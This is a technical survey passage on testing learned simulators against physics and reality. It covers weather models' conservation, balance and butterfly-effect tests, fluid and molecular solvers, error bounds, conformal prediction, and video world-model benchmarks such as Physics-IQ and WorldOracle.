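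Recordings can test whether people's behavior stays within the assumed set, but only for the kinds of people recorded. If 3,000 recorded pedestrians all stay within the set, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 0.1%, provided the recordings are a fair sample. If only 30 of them use wheelchairs, the rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 10%.

A compromise is to assign probabilities to behaviours whose frequency is well known and treat the rest only as possible. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that can represent both kinds of uncertainty. If measurements showed that certain pedestrians step out less than once in a million encounters, the car might then drive faster past them. Someone would have to repeat the measurements once driverless cars are common, since people may step out more often when they learn that the cars always stop.

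## Checking numerical simulators of weather, fluids and materials

Air, water and molecules, unlike pedestrians, follow equations that physicists have long known. Learned simulators of these systems also output numbers with units instead of pictures, so a tester doesn't need a tracker to find objects. A weather model takes the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at each point of a grid around the Earth and predicts the same quantities some hours later. A model of a material predicts the motion of each atom.

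Specifications can therefore be much more precise than for video. They can include the governing equations, conserved quantities such as mass and energy, and symmetries. For example, shifting the starting state of a fluid in a uniform, endless channel should shift the result by the same distance. Specifications can also rule out outcomes known to be impossible, such as a hurricane developing in dry air.

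Weather is the main test case. Models such as Huawei's Pangu-Weather learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a global record that combines observations with a physics-based model.

### Error against observations

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean square error

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i - o_i)^2}$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast in grid cell $i$, $o_i$ the observed value and $w_i$ the cell's share of the Earth's surface. No instrument covers every cell, so testers usually take $o_i$ from ERA5 or a similar analysis. A model trained on ERA5 then gets no penalty for copying its faults, such as cyclone winds that are too weak.

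Differences in starting data can also distort a comparison. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, pointed out that Pangu's developers started its forecasts from ERA5, which uses observations up to six hours later than those available to the competing forecast from the European weather centre, ECMWF. The later observations add about six hours of forecast skill. When both models started from the same ECMWF analysis, they were about equally accurate for three days, and Pangu was marginally better after that.

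A low RMSE can also come from blurring. Suppose a storm with 40 m/s winds will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of zero if it is right and $40^2 + 40^2 = 3200$ if it is wrong, or 1600 on average. A forecast of 20 m/s in both towns always has an error of $20^2 + 20^2 = 800$. The second forecast has the lower average error, although it describes a storm that can't happen. Training a network to minimise squared error therefore makes it blur whatever it can't predict.

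Bonavita compares forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri, in July 2023, made five and a half days ahead. Pangu predicted a central pressure of 986 hectopascals (hPa) and ECMWF's model predicted 957. The real value was 944, and lower pressure means a stronger storm.

### Mass, water and energy

Small violations of a conservation law add up over a rollout. If a simulator of a closed system gains 0.01% in mass at each step, then after 1,000 steps the mass has grown by a factor of

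$$1.0001^{1000} \approx 1.105$$

or about 10.5%. A test of single steps would report only the 0.01%. For a weather model with six-hour steps, 1,000 steps is 250 days, while a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and would gain 0.4%. Even this would raise the average pressure at the Earth's surface by about 4 hPa.

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, calculate the mass of dry air from the surface pressure $p_s$, which divided by gravity $g$ gives the mass of air above each square metre. They subtract the water vapour $V$ in that column and add up the cells, each with area $A_i$:

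$$M_d = \sum_i A_i \left( \frac{p_{s,i}}{g} - V_i \right)$$

The slope of a straight line fitted to $M_d$ over the forecast gives the drift per day, which should be close to zero. Water and energy enter and leave the atmosphere, so the test subtracts the ERA5 trend from their drift.

The ten-day forecasts started on every day of 2020. The amount of dry air drifted by only a few thousandths of a percent per day, but Pangu lost 0.27% of its water vapour per day relative to ERA5, and GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, gained 0.18%. This drift is minor in a ten-day forecast but matters a great deal if such a model is run as a climate simulator. If Pangu's loss continued at the same rate for a year, almost two thirds of the vapour would be gone.

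NeuralGCM did best on most of these tests. It uses a conventional solver to compute air flow and a neural network to handle clouds, rain and other small-scale processes. However, its near-perfect score for dry air is weak evidence because the calculation used surface pressures from ERA5 instead of the model's own.

Developers can also force a model to obey a law. The simplest way is to rescale the total mass after every step. *Physics-constrained deep learning postprocessing of temperature and humidity* (2022) describes networks with physical relations between the variables built into their architecture, which reduced violations of those relations to the computer's rounding error. But a correct total doesn't put the air in the right place. A rescaled forecast could remove air over Europe and add it over the Pacific, and a forecast in which nothing ever moves conserves everything. A stricter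 test applies the conservation law to each cell, where the residual is

$$r = \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \nabla \cdot (\rho\,\mathbf{u})$$

for air of density $\rho$ and velocity $\mathbf{u}$. It is zero if the mass in a cell changes only by what flows in and out.

### Balance and blur

Away from the equator, the force from differences in pressure nearly balances the effect of the Earth's rotation. The wind that would make this balance exact, the *geostrophic* wind, has speed

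$$V_g = \frac{g}{f}\,\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta x}$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in height of a surface of constant pressure over a horizontal distance $\Delta x$, and $f$ depends on latitude. At 45 degrees, $f$ is about 0.000103 per second, so a slope of 60 metres in 500 kilometres requires a wind of about 11 m/s. If the model predicts 8 m/s in the same direction, the residual is about 3 m/s.

Here the residual should be as large as the real atmosphere's, which testers estimate from ERA5, rather than zero. Real winds depart from the balance, and these departures are associated with rising air, clouds and rain. Bonavita found that Pangu's departures were too weak and weakened further as the forecast went on. Vertical motion calculated from its winds was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts at the same nominal resolution. That figure covers only a few days in September 2023, so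 the exact percentage is uncertain.

Blur is easiest to measure with a *spectrum*, which shows how much of the wind's energy is in waves of each length. Kasteleyn and colleagues define a model's effective resolution as the wavelength below which its forecasts contain less than half the energy in ERA5. They also test *hydrostatic* balance, which relates the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature. The table gives their results for ten-day forecasts and includes HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, for comparison. Excess imbalance is a model's departure from hydrostatic balance minus ERA5's.

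| | HRES | NeuralGCM | Pangu | GraphCast | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water drift (% per day) | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.27 | +0.18 | no data |
| Energy drift (% per day) | −0.010 | +0.003 | −0.018 | −0.002 | no data |
| Effective resolution (km) | 112 | 315 | 505 | 1,127 | 3,128 |
| Excess geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 28.8 |
| Excess hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) | −1.7 | −11.9 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −33.6 |

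GraphCast's effective resolution was 320 km after 12 hours, so most of its blur develops during the forecast. NeuralGCM's stayed at 315 km, the finest its grid allows. FuXi, another learned model, instead had too much energy at fine scales, possibly noise from the grid, and its winds and pressures no longer matched at all after ten days.

The hydrostatic results are harder to interpret. All the models are closer to perfect balance than ERA5, and Kasteleyn and colleagues take this as a sign of smoothing in the learned ones. But they also note that most of ERA5's imbalance comes from how its makers interpolate between levels and insert observations, so a model that lacks this imbalance may just have failed to learn an artefact.

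### Response to a controlled disturbance

A weather model can forecast accurately by recognising familiar patterns. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tested whether the Pangu model had learned anything more general by disturbing an artificial atmosphere in one place and comparing the response with theory.

They started from the average weather of a season, $\bar{x}$, which is smoother than any single day in the training data. Pangu, written $N$, would normally change this state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

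$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big(N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\big) + F$$

Without a disturbance, the atmosphere then stays at $\bar{x}$. In some experiments, $F$ is an added source such as steady heating. In the others, $F$ is zero and the disturbance is part of the starting state. Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, since nothing in Pangu's training prevents that.

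In Hakim and Masanam's tests of a learned weather model, disturbances spread at realistic speeds. In one experiment, they lowered a pressure surface by 100 metres at one point over the North Pacific and left the air at rest. After one hour, the air was flowing towards the low at about 5 m/s. After three hours it had reached 10 m/s and was turning clockwise, and after six hours it blew nearly parallel to the height contours, as geostrophic balance requires. In another experiment, weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they started more than about 5 hPa below their surroundings. A strong one quickly decayed when Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour.

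These results are impressive for a network that was never taught physics. But they were compared with theory and earlier studies rather than with the same experiments in a physics-based model, so the comparison supports the direction of each response better than its exact size.

Very small disturbances gave the opposite result. In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow explosively in storm clouds and then spread to larger scales, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu for this by running five forecasts from nearly identical starting states. They took the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere and divided it by 1,000. To measure how far the forecasts diverged, they added the variances of the two horizontal wind components:

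$$\text{DKE} = \text{var}(u) + \text{var}(v)$$

In Pangu, this difference in kinetic energy grew only about threefold in three days, whereas in the physics-based model ICON it ended up five orders of magnitude larger. Pangu's behavior would imply that forecasts could reach arbitrarily far ahead if the starting measurements were accurate enough.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, a 2026 follow-up by Selz and Craig, repeated the test on six AI models, including GraphCast, NeuralGCM and Microsoft's Aurora. Some showed fast growth, but it should have been concentrated where rain was falling and wasn't. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the growth disappeared when the model ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. The growth came from rounding errors, so a tester who measured only the growth rate would have passed these models for the wrong reason.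 All the forecasts started from a single date in June 2021, but the models' behaviour differed so much from ICON's that another date probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They also trained networks to run the weather backwards, which should fail almost immediately because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. One network still predicted the weather 6.5 days into the past with useful skill, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

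One test of this explanation used a simplified set of equations with 8 slow and 256 fast variables. A network trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast well but had no butterfly effect. Training on every variable at every step made tiny errors grow quickly and backward runs blow up, as they should, but it also made forecasts of the slow variables about seven times worse. The weather model Pangu showed a similar trade-off. The version with one-hour steps amplified small errors much more realistically than the version with 24-hour steps, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3. Accumulated error may explain part of that loss, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps.

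Everyday forecasts start with errors about 1,000 times larger than these disturbances, and AI models respond to errors of that size fairly realistically. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing effect harms ordinary forecasts, but without it the models can't be used to study the limits of prediction.

### Ensembles and unusual storms

Because the weather is chaotic, forecasters run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that should cover the range of possible outcomes. If an ensemble of 49 is well calibrated, the real value should be higher than all 49 forecasts one time in 50. If it is higher one time in ten, the ensemble is too narrow or too low. A common overall score is the continuous ranked probability score:

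$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

Here $y$ is the real value, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the ensemble. The first term penalises distance from $y$, and the second rewards spread. Lower scores are better. If the wind is 12 m/s, a single forecast of 10 m/s scores 2, and an ensemble split evenly between 10 and 14 m/s scores $2 - 1 = 1$.

Several newer models generate ensembles directly, which removes much of the cause of blurring. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones, estimating how much probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual position. On this measure, Google DeepMind's FGN beat the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and its older GenCast did so for 78%. The comparison uses only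 ensemble members in which the storm exists, but the AI models also produced the storm more often.

FGN and GenCast both still underestimated the storms' peak winds for most of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. Chalumeau and colleagues also found calibration errors in both learned models. So the problem Bonavita noticed with Doksuri persists in much better models. A good CRPS doesn't rule it out. In an earlier period, GenCast had a better CRPS around cyclones than FourCastNet 3 but a larger error in peak wind.

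It is less certain how learned models handle storms stronger than any in their training data. Chalumeau and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2025), among others, for results suggesting that the models depend on conditions that are common in their training data. The storms Chalumeau and colleagues studied came after the training period but weren't necessarily stronger than those in the training data, so good track predictions for them don't show how the models handle stronger storms. Unusual paths can also be a problem. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun.

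Producing an extreme storm in a simulator is easier than predicting a real one. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used an optimisation method to find small changes to the starting weather that would turn Hurricane Fiona of 2022 towards the US coast. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Hurricane Sandy's. There are no observations of such a storm to compare it with, so a planner who wants to rely on it would need to run the same starting state in an independent physics-based model.

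Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, examine physical structure in 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and cyclones. They compute 25 quantities, such as the flow of moisture into a region, from both the forecast and ERA5, and convert each error $E$ into a score using a fixed scale $S$:

$$q = 100\,e^{-(E/S)^2}$$

FengWu, the best of six AI models, scored 46 overall, and the American physics-based model GFS scored 27. These scores don't show that FengWu obeys physics better, because they measure agreement with ERA5. A storm that obeys physical laws can still lose points if it is in the wrong place. The AI models also started from ERA5, while GFS didn't. GFS scored 30 when judged against its own analyses.

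The separate scores are more useful. Aurora simulated the winds around the centre of cyclones best, and GraphCast simulated the warm core best. For one cyclone, two models had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 standard measures, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points. Overall, though, models ranked similarly on physics scores and ordinary accuracy, with a correlation of 0.89.

### Fluids and molecules

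Learned solvers for fluid equations are attractive mainly because they are fast. A fair test of that speed compares them with the fastest standard solver that reaches the same accuracy. In two dimensions, a grid ten times finer has 100 times as many cells, and many standard solvers then also need ten times as many time steps, so the work increases 1,000-fold. If a network is only as accurate as the coarse solver, timing it against the fine one overstates its speedup by a factor of 1,000. McGreivy and Hakim (Ammar Hakim, not the Hakim of the weather tests) have criticised such weak baselines in machine-learned equation solving.

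For molecules, the usual test compares predicted forces on atoms with forces from quantum-mechanical calculations, but a low average error doesn't guarantee a stable simulation. A run of one nanosecond with steps of one femtosecond takes a million steps, and small errors can push the atoms into arrangements that are missing from the training data. If two atoms come too close and the network doesn't predict a force that pushes them apart, the molecule may break up or the temperature may rise sharply. The test set contains few such arrangements, so errors on them hardly affect the average.

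One safeguard is to have the network predict the energy $E$ and compute the forces from its slope, $\mathbf{F} = -\nabla E$. Moving the atoms around a closed path then takes no net work, so the forces can't create energy. The predicted energy may still be wrong, so testers also need to run long simulations, check the total energy for drift, and compare the distances between atoms with known values.

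### From a residual to an error bound

A small residual doesn't necessarily mean a small error, but mathematics can sometimes connect the two. Suppose a steady temperature field $u$ satisfies the linear equations $Au = b$ and a simulator proposes $\hat{u}$. The residual $r = b - A\hat{u}$ can be computed without knowing $u$. Since $A(u - \hat{u}) = r$,

$$\lVert u - \hat{u} \rVert \le \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

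where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector. If that factor is 0.01, a residual of 0.02 allows an error as large as 2.

For a system that changes over time, let $L$ be the fastest rate at which nearby states can separate and $R$ the largest residual at any moment. The error after time $t$ is then at most

$$e^{Lt}\,\lVert e_0 \rVert + \frac{e^{Lt} - 1}{L}\,R$$

where $e_0$ is the initial error. If errors double every day, the first factor is about 1,000 after ten days. In storm clouds they grow far faster, so for weather the bound soon becomes too large to be useful. It also assumes that the equations are right and that somebody has a valid value of $L$ and has measured the residual everywhere, including between grid points.

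Such bounds work better in calmer systems. *Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a model from the early 2010s that controlled a data centre's cooling. It compressed about 100 temperature readings into ten or fewer numbers and predicted how they would respond to a change in the cooling. Before each prediction, it calculated a bound on the error. The bound was a few percent within the range of the model's measurements and about 10% outside it, and the model treated extrapolations beyond some tens of seconds as unreliable. These results are for one facility, with constants measured there.

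Ghosh argues that visual plausibility and physical consistency are independent, and that generated video is generally plausible but not consistent. Weather forecasts support at least the claim that plausibility doesn't guarantee consistency, since Bonavita found that Pangu's maps looked much like ECMWF's despite their weak vertical motion. Ghosh also says that, in return for weaker guarantees, learned models can represent sharp moving fronts and other nonlinear behaviour that the older compressed models fail to capture, transfer knowledge between sites, and predict much further ahead. In one of his proposals, a learned model suggests actions and a simpler model with known error bounds approves or rejects them.

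### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses any model's past errors to produce an error range, without equations. Suppose a tester has 99 past forecasts of the wind at an airport and wants a range that contains the true wind at least 90% of the time.

1. Compute the absolute error of each forecast and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
2. Take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. This is the 90th, say 3.2 m/s.
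3. Report each new forecast as the predicted wind plus or minus 3.2 m/s.

The guarantee holds if the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the old ones, because it then falls in the first 90 with probability 90%. To cover a whole rollout, the tester can score each case by its largest error at any time step.

The argument holds only if the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning every order of them is equally probable. Weather cases are not, because storms last for days, seasons differ, and developers update their models. Ghosh points out that the guarantee is weakest when a controller tries something new, since its actions create conditions that the past cases don't include.

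The 90% figure is also an average over all cases. If storms occur on 2% of days, a range that contains the true wind on 92% of ordinary days but never on stormy days still meets the target. An airport could calibrate stormy days separately, but it would need at least nine past storms to get a 90% range.

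## Comparing generated video with recordings of the same event

Testing a video simulator against reality usually requires filming real events and comparing the footage with the simulator's predictions, because there is no existing record to check against, as there is for weather forecasts. Unlike calculating a residual, this comparison doesn't require a known physical law, so it also works for towels and spilled drinks.

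### Collections, frames and outcomes

A tester can compare the statistics of whole collections of clips, compare each generated frame with the real one, or compare only how the event turned out.

*Fréchet Video Distance* (FVD) compares collections. I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions, turns each clip into a list of numbers. A program then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists for the real clips ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

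$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) is better, but the formula ignores which clip belongs to which starting point. Suppose a real gripper lifts a piece of fruit in 60 of 100 attempts. Given the same starts, a simulator also shows 60 lifts and 40 misses, but all its misses are in cases where the real gripper succeeded. Its FVD could be close to zero even though 80 of the 100 outcomes are wrong.

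FVD is also a weak test of motion. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) distorted real videos either the same way in every frame or differently from frame to frame, which made the picture flicker. Individual frames in both sets scored equally well on a standard measure of image quality. Flicker raised FVD by 36% on videos of the sky but by only 4% on videos of faces. They could also lower FVD sharply by choosing the right subset from a pool of generated clips in which nothing moved.

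Features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained without labels, made the distance much more sensitive to flicker. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) explains that appearance accounts for more of the distance than flicker does when the features come from I3D, and for less when they come from VideoMAE-v2. But even with better features, the distance compares collections of videos, as do alternatives such as the one proposed in *Beyond FVD* (2024), so none of them can detect the swapped outcomes.

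Frame-by-frame measures do use the matching recording. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE) between pixels, which people often convert to decibels as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, $\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$. Suppose the fruit covers 1% of the picture and differs from its background by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a false lift, the fruit is missing from one place and present in another, so 2% of the pixels are wrong, the MSE is 0.005 and the PSNR is 23 decibels. A clip with the correct outcome that is too bright by 0.1 everywhere scores worse, at only 20 decibels. Other common measures, SSIM and LPIPS, compare local structure or neural-network features, but they still average mostly over background.

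Comparing outcomes avoids this problem because it checks only whether the fruit ended up in the hand. But it can miss everything that happened on the way. For example, a simulated arm that passes through a cup and then lifts the fruit gets a full score if the cup looks normal at the end.

### Physics-IQ

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) presents Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from 66 filmed experiments. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. The researchers filmed each experiment twice, from three angles, for eight seconds. A video generator receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a description of the scene, and has to produce the remaining five seconds.

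A program marks the pixels that change between frames, which gives a map of the motion, and compares the real and generated maps by their *intersection over union*:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

One version of this score measures whether motion occurs in the same places in both videos, another also considers when it occurs, and a third considers where and how much. The fourth measure is the mean squared error (MSE) between the generated and real frames. A frozen clip can't do well on the three overlap scores because it has no motion to overlap with the real motion, though it could do well on several law-based tests.

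Even two real takes of the same experiment don't overlap perfectly. Their average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.68 for where things moved and 0.54 for where and when they moved. Motamed and colleagues therefore scaled the combined score so that a second real take gets 100. The best generator in January 2025, VideoPoet, got 29.5.

According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), a score of 100 means that generated video is indistinguishable from a real second take, but only in its motion maps. These maps don't identify objects, so a ball that turns into an orange and rolls along the right path would lose points only for its changed pixels.

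### An audit of the recordings

A benchmark of this kind depends on its recordings and descriptions. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) checked the 198 reference videos and found problems with more than half.

In 69 cases the description was unclear. Some were factually wrong, and others didn't make clear which actions had finished before the generator took over. In one experiment, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The description didn't indicate the ball's speed, so a ball that stopped short of the duck would have fitted it. The new version says that the ball hits the duck.

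Another 59 videos, some of them in both groups, contained movement unrelated to the experiment. For example, mechanical grabbers that released falling objects showed up more strongly in the motion map than the objects did. Rädsch and colleagues removed such movement by freezing parts of the reference videos. All six generators in their study then scored lower, which suggests they had been getting credit for irrelevant motion. Some of the drop may also have occurred because a generator that correctly shows the grabber moving now has motion with no match in the reference.

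They also changed the scaling. The original score divided the average overlap by the average for real takes, which gave repeatable experiments more weight. Suppose two real takes overlap by 0.9 in one experiment and by 0.3 in another. A generator that does as well as a second take on the first and scores zero on the second would get $0.9/1.2 = 75\%$. In the opposite case it would get 25%. The new score compares each experiment with its own second take. With $v$ for the generated video's value and $r$ for the second take's,

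$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{r_{\text{MSE}}}{v_{\text{MSE}}}\right) + \sum_{\text{3 IoUs}} \min\left(1, \frac{v_{\text{IoU}}}{r_{\text{IoU}}}\right)\right]$$

For example, the real takes might have IoUs of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60 and an MSE of 0.002, while a generated clip has IoUs of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.24 and an MSE of 0.008. Dividing the clip's IoUs by the real ones gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and dividing the real MSE by the clip's gives 0.25. The mean of these four parts gives the clip a score of about 34 out of 100, roughly what the best generators in the study averaged.

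Grok Imagine Video came first with 34.8, followed by HunyuanVideo 1.5 with 33.4 and Wan 2.2 with 32.2. Wan had been first under the original rules. Sora 2 scored 26.5 with the improved prompts and 15.7 with the old ones. One run of Sora 2 from October 2025 scored 40.6 with the old prompts, so the service had become much worse at this task by April 2026. A tester who relies on a commercial simulator may have to repeat the validation whenever the company changes the model, which it may do without notice.

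Two later papers report higher scores. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) adds an internal state trained to predict how the scene will develop. *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026) has a VLM plan each event and check that it happened before the generator continues.

| System | From one image | From three seconds of video |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano with a physical registry, best of ten candidates | 45.8 | 52.1 |
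| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| Magi-1 | 30.2 | 48.4 |
| MiniMax H3, in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax H3, in *Get the Next Moment Right* | 36.4 | 42.9 |
| MiniMax H3 with event planning | 38.4 | 47.4 |

The two papers' scores for unmodified MiniMax H3 given video differ by five points, so a gap of a few points between papers means little. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* also reports scores of 51.2 and 55.1, but for a model trained on the centre camera's videos and tested on the left and right cameras' views of the same experiments. Scores under the original and revised rules aren't interchangeable. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 59.7 for Cosmos 3 Super from video under the original rules, compared with 48.0 in the table.

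Most systems do better when given video as input because it shows motion already under way. The remaining errors are often obvious. In one recording, a potato sinks into a liquid, but in the video MiniMax H3 generated, it floats up and vanishes, and a second potato appears above the glass.

### WorldOracle: replaying a robot's actions

Physics-IQ describes an experiment in words, but a robot's simulator has to respond to exact commands. Duan and colleagues therefore based WorldOracle, released in October 2026, on *paired executions*, which are real recordings with the same start and actions as the simulator's rollouts.

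The test set has 335 recordings. In 275 of them, each about two minutes long, people operated one of two kinds of robot, the AgiBot G2 or the YAM, or did the task with their own hands. A learned policy controlled the AgiBot in the other 60, which average 23 seconds. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most recordings contain several attempts, and about 40% of the attempts in the human-operated set fail. The procedure has four steps:

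1. Annotators divide each recording into attempts and mark the frame that shows each result.
2. GPT-5.5 writes conditions that are true of that frame, such as "The banana is on the table."
3. The simulator receives the first frame and all the recorded actions. It replays them *open loop*, which means that the actions stay the same whatever happens in the rollout.
4. GPT-5.5 checks the conditions on the corresponding simulated frames, and programs compute the other scores.

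*Physical state correctness* is the share of conditions that the simulated frames meet, averaged over attempts. *Interaction spatial alignment* measures how close the arms, hands and objects are to their real positions. A displacement of up to 30 pixels gets the full score, and one of 150 pixels or more gets zero. *Key interaction area fidelity* compares the generated and real images only inside the outlines of the arms and objects. For simulators that produce several camera views, *multi-view action coherence* measures whether the arm is in the right place in every view. The main overall score averages the first three metrics.

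Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on the robots and three on human hands, with Cosmos 3 in both groups. These are the results for the AgiBot:

| Model | Overall, first 30 s | Overall, full recording | Outcome, policy recordings | Spatial alignment, policy recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 57.0 | 78.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.99 | 26.60 | 34.3 | 59.8 |
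| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 27.2 | 43.0 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 62.2 | 51.6 |

GE-Sim 2.0 clearly leads overall. It draws the commanded position of each gripper onto the camera image before generating the next frames, which may help it keep the arm in the right place. But its underlying model had also trained on the AgiBot G1, a similar robot. On the YAM, its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds fell from about 20 points to about 7.

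On the policy recordings, IRASim scored higher than GE-Sim on outcomes (62.2 to 57.0), despite much worse spatial alignment. With 60 recordings, each outcome score has a margin of error of about seven points, so IRASim's lead may be chance, but its deficit in alignment is far too large to be. A single attempt can also do well on one score and badly on the other. In one, the simulated arm moved almost correctly (80.8 for alignment), but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open. In another, the simulated gripper held the yellow towel as it should, but the arm and towel were far from their real positions (9.7 for alignment).

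Every model simulated arms better than objects. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for arm alignment and 45.4 for object alignment, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, while the object's motion also depends on contact, weight and friction.

The outcome score gives partial credit, so a score of 62 doesn't mean that 62% of attempts ended correctly. If the simulated gripper lifts one of three pieces of fruit when the real gripper missed it, the conditions for the other two may still hold, and the video scores 67 despite getting the attempt wrong. A similar effect may explain why JointControlVideo, tested on human hands, kept an outcome score of about 56 over the full recordings while its spatial alignment fell from 57 to 24. The scores are more reliable for comparing models. When 119 people judged 128 pairs of rollouts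 against the recordings, they preferred the higher-scoring rollout 88% to 93% of the time.

### Invented success

The false lift on the fruit table is a case of *invented success*, in which the simulator turns a failed attempt into a successful one. Training data with few failures make this error likely. Suppose 95% of the recorded grasps succeed, so the odds of a lift are 19 to 1. If the gripper is slightly to one side of the fruit, a position five times as common among misses as among lifts, the odds fall to 19 to 5. A simulator that had learned the frequencies perfectly would still show a lift 79% of the time. If 20% of the recorded grasps failed instead, the same gripper position would give odds of 4 to 5, or a 44% chance of a lift.

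The commands can also lead the simulator to wrong predictions. A skilled operator who misses the fruit usually opens the gripper and tries again, so in most recordings an arm that rises after closing its gripper is holding something. A network could learn to treat the rising arm as evidence of a successful grasp. The obvious remedy is to include recordings in which the arm comes up empty.

For this reason, about 20% of the attempts in Duan and colleagues' AgiBot training set are failed or poorly executed. All five robot models trained on that mixture, so the scores don't show how much it helped. The mixture wasn't enough by itself, since four of the five models scored only 51 to 56 on outcomes in the first 30 seconds.

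The test set needs failed attempts as well as successful ones. A simulator that always shows success would predict the correct outcome for 95% of attempts if 5% of them failed, but for only 60% if 40% failed. Even with many failures in the test set, an average over all attempts can hide a bias toward success. A tester should separately count how many real failures the simulator shows as successes, because these errors make a bad policy look good.

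### How errors grow in long rollouts

Robot simulators usually generate a few frames at a time and use the latest ones as the starting point for the next few. IRASim produces 15 frames per step. Generating all 3,600 frames of a two-minute recording at 30 frames per second would take it 240 steps.

Suppose each step adds a new error $b$ to an object's position and multiplies the existing error by $a$. After $n$ steps the error is

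$$e_n = b\,\frac{a^n - 1}{a - 1}$$

With $b = 1$ millimetre and $a = 1.03$, the error is about 11 millimetres after 10 steps and 61 centimetres after 100. Without the 3% growth, the error after 100 steps would be only 10 centimetres.

Real rollouts can fail more abruptly. If the simulator shows the fruit being lifted when it actually stayed on the table, the recorded commands no longer match the simulated scene, and the simulated hand may reach to where the fruit used to be. The network also learned to continue sharp, real frames but now has to continue its own output, which may contain blur or a bent gripper that never occurred in training.

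The drop in the table understates the decline, because the score for the full recording includes the first 30 seconds. If that score is an even average over time, Cosmos 3 scored about 17 on the rest of the recording and GE-Sim about 60. Short tests can also give the wrong ranking. Cosmos 3 was ahead of IRASim for the first minute, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds. Giving a model more past frames doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the decline. Ctrl-World receives six and lost 19 points, while IRASim receives one and lost 14.

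### Events with many correct futures

A recording shows only one of the things that could have happened, which limits all these comparisons. If a ball lands on a ridge and may roll either way, a simulator that shows it rolling left is not wrong just because the filmed ball rolled right. In the earlier notation, the recording is one member of $W$, the set of histories the real scene could produce, and the rollout may be another. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can penalize a valid alternative.

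Recording the same event repeatedly helps when the real outcomes differ slightly, as with a splash that looks a little different each time. Two recordings are too few for a ball balanced on a ridge, which can roll down either side. If both sides are equally likely, the two recordings will show the same side half the time, and a generated video of the ball rolling down the other side would then look like a clear error.

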